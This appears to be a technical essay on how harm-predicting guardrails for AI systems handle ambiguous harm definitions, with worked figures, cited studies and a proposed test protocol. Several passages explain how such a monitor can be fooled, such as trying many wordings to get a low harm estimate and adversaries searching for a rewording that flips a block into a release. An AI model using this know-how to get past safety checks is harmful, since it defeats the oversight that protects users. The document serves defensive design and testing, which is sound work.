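Bengio and colleagues, who designed the Scientist AI, expect much of the protection against bad wording to come from the predictor itself. When a harm predicate is ambiguous, the predictor should give each plausible reading a probability instead of settling on one. They call this semantic coverage. A predictor has it for a set of questions if it never confidently excludes the intended reading, unless the data prove that reading wrong. The uncertainty in the estimate then includes doubt about what the words mean.

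### Three ways to combine readings

Suppose the harm predicate is "someone is seriously injured". The predictor gives a probability of 0.7 to the reading "someone spends a night in hospital" and 0.3 to the reading "someone needs medical treatment". For the man with the chainsaw, the probability of harm is 0.01 under the first reading and 0.06 under the second. A guardrail could turn these into a single estimate in at least three ways:

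| Rule | Estimate | Verdict with a threshold of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by the probability of each reading | 0.025 | release |
| Highest estimate under any plausible reading | 0.06 | block |
| Probability that the outcome is a harm under at least one reading | 0.06 to 0.07 | block |

The last figure is 0.06 because anyone who spends a night in hospital has also needed treatment. It would be 0.07 if the two kinds of harm never occurred together.

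The 2026 guardrail uses the predictor's probability of H. When the meaning of H is uncertain, the rules of probability make this a weighted average across its possible meanings. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* takes the highest estimate across plausible theories of the world, which would cover ambiguous wording only if each theory included a reading of the definition. The fixed threshold in the 2025 paper is compatible with any of the three rules. But Bengio and colleagues warn in that paper that a capable AI's planning could amplify a small ambiguity in its safety instructions, which is a reason to prefer a strict rule.

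The average across readings is the best estimate of the probability that the harm the designers meant will happen. The maximum and the probability of harm under at least one reading are more cautious. Both need a cutoff for which readings are plausible, because almost any sentence has some far-fetched reading under which an answer is dangerous. The probability of harm under at least one reading also grows with the number of readings. If ten readings each gave a harm probability of 0.01, and no two of the harms could occur together, the average and maximum would both be 0.01, but the probability of harm under at least one reading would be 0.10.

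Under the log-odds rule, averaging can hide a hazard. Suppose the two readings have these probabilities when the guardrail withholds or releases the answer:

| Reading | Weight | Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night in hospital | 0.7 | 0.2% | 1% | 1.62 |
| Medical treatment | 0.3 | 5% | 6% | 0.19 |
| Weighted average | | 1.64% | 2.5% | 0.43 |

When α is 1, the guardrail releases the answer, even though it should withhold it under the more probable reading. The broader reading contributes most of the probability in both situations, so it largely determines the comparison's result. The hazardous reading pushes the guardrail towards withholding, but only from 0.19 to 0.43. Designers could avoid the problem by calculating the rise separately for each reading and using either the highest rise or the average, which is 1.19 here.

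The predictor may also miss a reading altogether. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer can propose a small set of statements relevant to a question, and the system averages the predictor's answers over several such sets. If these statements included interpretations of the harm predicate, 20 independent samples would miss a reading with a weight of 5% about 36% of the time. The estimate would then vary between queries, depending on whether the samples included the dangerous reading.

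### Why the intended reading might survive

Bengio and colleagues expect semantic coverage mainly because of an argument about compression. A statement such as "the user broke a bone" can help explain X-rays, hospital bills and complaints in several languages, as well as statements that follow from it or contradict it. The same words also occur inside people's claims. If a predictor gave them one meaning as a fact and another inside a claim, it would need a more complicated account of the data, and the odd meaning would keep conflicting with other evidence. Because sentences are built from familiar parts, the predictor should also be able to interpret many it has never seen.

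They assume this and support it with informal arguments. They cite the abilities of existing language models, but add that skill with language does not guarantee that a statement refers to what it should. Besides tests with paraphrases and translations, they suggest checking whether the predictor's answers respect entailments and contradictions, and whether it distinguishes a fact from a claim, as in "the user was injured" and "the user says he was injured". Testers could also ask factual questions in areas where the training data consist mostly of claims. This test matters especially for harm definitions, because few sources would record as a direct measurement that an AI's answer had led to an injury.

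The compression argument applies mainly to meanings that many speakers share, and a designer may have a different one in mind. A predictor trained on British police reports would benefit from keeping several senses of "serious" open, but it could not determine which one a guardrail's designers meant unless they said so. A note explaining the definition is therefore useful even if the predictor has learned every sense of the word.

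The 2026 paper also addresses overconfidence, which matters when the predictor puts a harm's probability close to zero. For a chosen level ρ, an estimate is overconfident if it falls below ρ/2 when the correct probability, given the data, is above ρ. With ρ at 1%, an overconfident estimate is one below 0.5% for a harm that should get more than 1%. Bengio and colleagues prove that such errors become vanishingly rare with enough training, assuming the predictor's estimates converge on the correct ones for the questions it receives in use. Rare errors can remain after any finite amount of training, and a person who tries many wordings to get a low estimate could find one.

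### A clear definition of the wrong event

Considering several readings of a harm definition helps only if one of them covers the event the designers care about. Suppose they copy the British police category of serious injury, which excludes people who die. The text is clear, so the predictor has only one reading to consider. An answer might raise the chance of a death from 0.01% to 2% while leaving the chance of a non-fatal serious injury at 0.1%. The average, the maximum and the probability that at least one reading applies are then all 0.1%, and the rise in log-odds is zero, so the guardrail releases the answer whichever of these measures it uses.

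If the definition leaves out the deaths, a predictor that counts them is misreading it. Designers have to find this kind of mistake in the definition by checking which outcomes it includes, because a more accurate predictor will follow the mistaken definition more closely.

### Averaging paraphrases or taking the highest

Designers can also ask the predictor about the same harm event in several wordings and average the answers. No one seems to have studied this method for harm estimates, but basic statistics show what it could achieve.

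If the correct probability is 2% and each wording shifts the log-odds by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, a single wording will give an estimate between 0.8% and 5.2% in 95% of cases. Averaging the log-odds of ten wordings narrows that range to between 1.5% and 2.7%. Averaging the probabilities instead would give estimates that are slightly too high, about 2.2% on average.

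A cautious designer might prefer to use the highest of the ten estimates. The highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which adds 0.77 to the log-odds here. An answer with a true probability of 2% would therefore typically get an estimate of about 4.2%. With a threshold of 4%, the three methods would make these errors:

| Method | Answers with a true 2% that it blocks | Answers with a true 6% that it releases |
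|---|---|---|
| One wording | 8% | 20% |
| Highest of ten | 55% | under 0.001% |
| Average of ten | under 0.001% | 0.3% |

Taking the highest estimate across paraphrases almost eliminates dangerous releases, but it blocks more than half of the answers that should pass. Averaging the estimates uses the same ten queries and makes few errors of either kind. Designers who want even fewer dangerous releases can lower the threshold. Bengio and colleagues similarly recommend setting the threshold conservatively enough to allow for estimation error in general. A lower threshold also makes the extra caution explicit, whereas the caution added by taking the highest estimate depends on how many paraphrases there are and how noisy the predictor is.

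The drawback can be even greater under the log-odds rule. If wording disturbs the two estimates independently, the highest of ten calculated rises will average about 1.1 for an answer that has no effect. With α at 1, the guardrail would withhold more than half of such answers.

These figures hold only if the errors are independent. Ten paraphrases that all contain the word "injured" will share any error that the word causes, and averaging cannot remove it. If half of the variance were common to all ten, averaging would release one in eight answers with a true probability of 6% and block 3% of those with a true probability of 2%. This is still better than using a single wording, but much worse than the figures in the table.

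Using the highest estimate is easier to defend across different readings of a harm definition than across paraphrases of it. Two readings describe different events, and the designers may have meant the more probable one. The highest estimate across paraphrases is often just the one with the largest upward error, because they all describe the same event.

### Making related estimates agree

Paleka and colleagues tested a more general correction on forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Their system generates a related question, such as a paraphrase or negation of the original, and gets the model's forecasts for both questions. It then replaces these with the consistent set of forecasts that would earn a trader the largest guaranteed profit from betting against the original forecasts. For two paraphrases, this is the same as averaging the log-odds, so forecasts of 50% and 60% would both become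 about 55%.

One round of correction does not make the system fully consistent. Suppose the model gives 50% to a question, 60% to its paraphrase and 70% to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. When asked the first question, the system pairs it with the second and answers about 55%. When asked the second, it uses the third and answers about 65%, so the two answers still differ. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried applying the correction to its own output, up to four times. With one related question per round, four rounds can require 16 forecasts for a single answer.

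Correcting the forecasts to follow a consistency rule made them more consistent on that rule, and repeating the correction increased the gain. The gain was largest for opposites, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for a rule about how forecasts should change with new evidence. Correcting for opposites and paraphrases together improved consistency on both. But the corrections did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate, or more consistent on other rules.

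In an earlier section, an invented model put the probability of harm at 30% when the question was about "harm" and implied 20% when it was about "no harm". The correction would give 24.7% for both wordings. The guardrail's two estimates would then agree, but 24.7% could be further from the truth than one of the original estimates.

In the second example, a model gives 3% for "injured" and 4% for "seriously injured", when the correct figures are 3% and 0.3%. The correction moves both estimates to about 3.5%. They now satisfy the rule for nested events, but the estimate for serious injury is still more than ten times too high, and the estimate for any injury is slightly less accurate than before.

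Correcting the gap would require a third question, about the share of injuries that are serious. Paleka and colleagues used the relationship among the three answers as a check but did not include it in their experiments on correction. It could be worth trying, because a share of one in ten may be easier to estimate than a probability of one in 500. In the earlier example using Costello and Watts's noise model, the average estimates were 6.8% for injury and 5.2% for serious injury, although the true probability of serious injury was 0.2%. With the same noise, the average estimate of a true 10% share would be 14%. Multiplying 6.8% by 14% gives about 1%, which is still about five times too high but much closer than 5.2%.

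### Standard wording

If different wordings give different answers, designers can also choose one and always use it. Ordinary software could put every harm question into the same form, naming both possible outcomes, for example "someone is injured, as opposed to nobody being injured". This would prevent people from choosing a definition to get the verdict they want.

Zhang and colleagues tested a form of standard wording on models' advice about risky decisions. They compared it with an instruction to identify both complementary probabilities and base the advice on those. Three models answered questions about 32 new scenarios at four levels of probability, three times each.

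| Prompt | Advice changed between the success and failure wordings | Average increase in risk rating with the failure wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational, one probability stated | 34.20% | 0.363 |
| Instruction to use the underlying probabilities | 22.83% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.68% | −0.010 |

The risk ratings are on a five-point scale. Stating both probabilities removed almost all of the difference. The remaining 6.68% is close to the 7.12% of cases in which the models changed their advice when given the same conversational prompt again. The instruction helped much less, even though it described how to reach the same information. Standardising the text before a model reads it seems safer than asking the model to ignore the phrasing.

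A guardrail could use this method for facts in the request, so that "90% of climbers return unhurt" always appears with "10% do not". It cannot use the method to produce its harm estimate, because it has no probability to restate until the predictor supplies one. Zhang and colleagues also caution that consistent advice may still be bad, and most of their scenarios had no correct answer to check it against.

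A standard harm question has the same limitation. If its wording always raises the log-odds by 0.5, every estimate will contain that error. Designers could compensate by using the same wording when they set the threshold, on cases where they know how often harm followed. They would have to reset the threshold whenever they changed the wording or retrained the predictor, because either could alter the error.

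Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral labels can also make a model more responsive to the definition. Alloula and colleagues found this with safety judges, but they warn that judges that adapt more readily may also be more vulnerable to false or irrelevant information. User-supplied text should therefore never be able to change the definition.

### Asking for several estimates

A predictor could also give several estimates in one response, which the guardrail would then average. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) includes an example in which OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol estimated the probability that Tomasz, a keen birdwatcher, drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a local birdwatching club. In one conversation, it gave a single estimate of 2%. In another, it gave five estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925% using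 the weights it assigned. Because a model writes each estimate after seeing the ones before it, five estimates in one response contain much less independent information than five separate answers.

Jhang compared four ways of answering on tasks with a correct solution. In one type of task, the models had to combine a base rate with a piece of evidence. In the other, the text presented the same facts in a positive or a negative frame. These are averages over four models, in percentage points:

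| Form of answer | Error when combining evidence | Gap between positive and negative frames |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 9.22 |
| Calculation in steps, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 4.04 |

Asking models for several estimates almost removed the effect of framing but made them worse at combining evidence. Also asking them to weight the estimates made both results worse. To find out why, Jhang took the responses that included weights and averaged the same estimates without using the weights, which changed the results by less than 0.1 points. The results therefore got worse because asking for weights changed the estimates the models produced, not because of how the estimates were averaged.

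Step-by-step calculation gave the best results on both types of task. This suggests it could help a guardrail when the request or a reliable source supplies the relevant rates. The result is weaker evidence for the case of the man with the chainsaw, because the model would first have to choose the rates, and the wording could affect that choice.

An earlier stage of the study also had mixed results. Jhang preregistered 45 tests on five model configurations, covering several kinds of bias. Eleven confirmed an effect, but only one effect was clearly larger than the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b was told that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, its answers were about 10 points further from 100% if it gave several weighted estimates. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved by about 4 points on the same test.

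Changing the numerical scale also had mixed effects. Some models tend to repeat a percentage from the question as their answer. When they had to answer on a scale from 0 to 13 instead of 0 to 100, the share of responses that repeated a number from the text fell from 31% to 1%. But the average error rose by 6.8 points, which a developer who measured only repetition would have missed.

Asking for estimates of several related events together may be more useful. In four of the configurations, this lowered the models' estimates for "A and B" relative to their estimates for "B" by an average of 2.3 to 3.4 points. In two of the four, the average for "A and B" was already lower than the average for "B" when the models estimated each event separately, so part of the change widened a gap that was already in the right direction. Jhang did not confirm that fewer individual answers broke the rule that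 "A and B" cannot be more probable than "B".

Designers could ask for the probabilities of three outcomes that cover every possibility: no injury, only minor injuries, and at least one serious injury. Rescaling the answers to add up to 100% guarantees that "injured" is at least as probable as "seriously injured". The gap between these two probabilities would still depend on the model's judgement. In Jhang's tests with three exhaustive options, letting the models answer freely and rescaling afterwards reduced the error slightly, but there was no confirmed improvement in how often they picked the right option.

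### A test for both failures

Any of these methods can make estimates more stable without making them more responsive to the definition. A test therefore has to include both same-event and event-changing rewordings. It could proceed as follows:

1. Write about thirty short outcomes close to the edge of the definition, such as a sprained wrist, a broken finger, a death a week later and a hole in a neighbour's roof. Ask several people which outcomes count as harm under each wording. Treat two wordings as equivalent only if people sort every outcome the same way. Designers will also see at this stage if a clear definition leaves out deaths.
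2. Write at least ten equivalent wordings of the broad definition and ten of the narrow one. Include a translation, a question about "no harm" and a list with an unusual example, since these have caused trouble for people or models. Keep some of the wordings for a final test.
3. Choose situations that call for different changes, such as the motorcyclist and the car driver, for whom "seriously" should lower the log-odds by about 0.8 and 1.7. Add a dangerous request paired with a harm that the answer could hardly cause, for which the estimate should be close to zero.
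4. Ask each question several times in separate conversations, to measure chance variation. If the guardrail uses the log-odds rule, ask every question with and without the AI's answer in the description, and check that the difference between the two estimates is stable as well.
5. Calculate how much the log-odds vary across equivalent wordings, beyond chance, and how far the average moves between the broad and narrow definitions. Count how often the verdict changes, using enough answers near the threshold for a small error to matter.
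6. Run the whole test on the finished guardrail, with any averaging or standard wording in place, and again after retraining.

Four invented predictors show why both kinds of rewording are necessary:

| Predictor | Standard deviation across equivalent wordings | Fall after adding "seriously", motorcyclist | Fall after adding "seriously", car driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| Ignores the definition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
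| Applies a fixed discount for "seriously" | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Correct on average, but sensitive to wording | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The first three predictors would pass a paraphrase test, but of those only the first, which is the correct one, would also pass a test of the average falls. The last predictor would pass only the test of the average falls. Testers would not catch the fixed discount if they used only one situation and the expected fall there happened to be 1.2.

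Assessing the last predictor requires several wordings of each definition, because repeating one wording repeats its error. If the standard deviation between wordings is 0.5, comparing one broad wording with one narrow wording measures the fall with a standard error of about 0.7, which is too imprecise to tell 0.8 from 1.7. Ten wordings of each definition reduce the standard error to about 0.22. If the errors are also independent between the two situations, the difference of 0.9 between the motorcyclist and the driver is then nearly three times its standard error.

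A predictor trained on these checks will probably do better on them than on new ones. Paleka and colleagues raise this problem for consistency training and suggest that an adversary could generate checks the forecaster is likely to fail. For a guardrail, the adversary could be a person or another model, given a fixed number of attempts to find an equivalent wording that changes a verdict from block to release. People would have to check each successful wording against the list of outcomes from the first step to confirm that it still described the same event.
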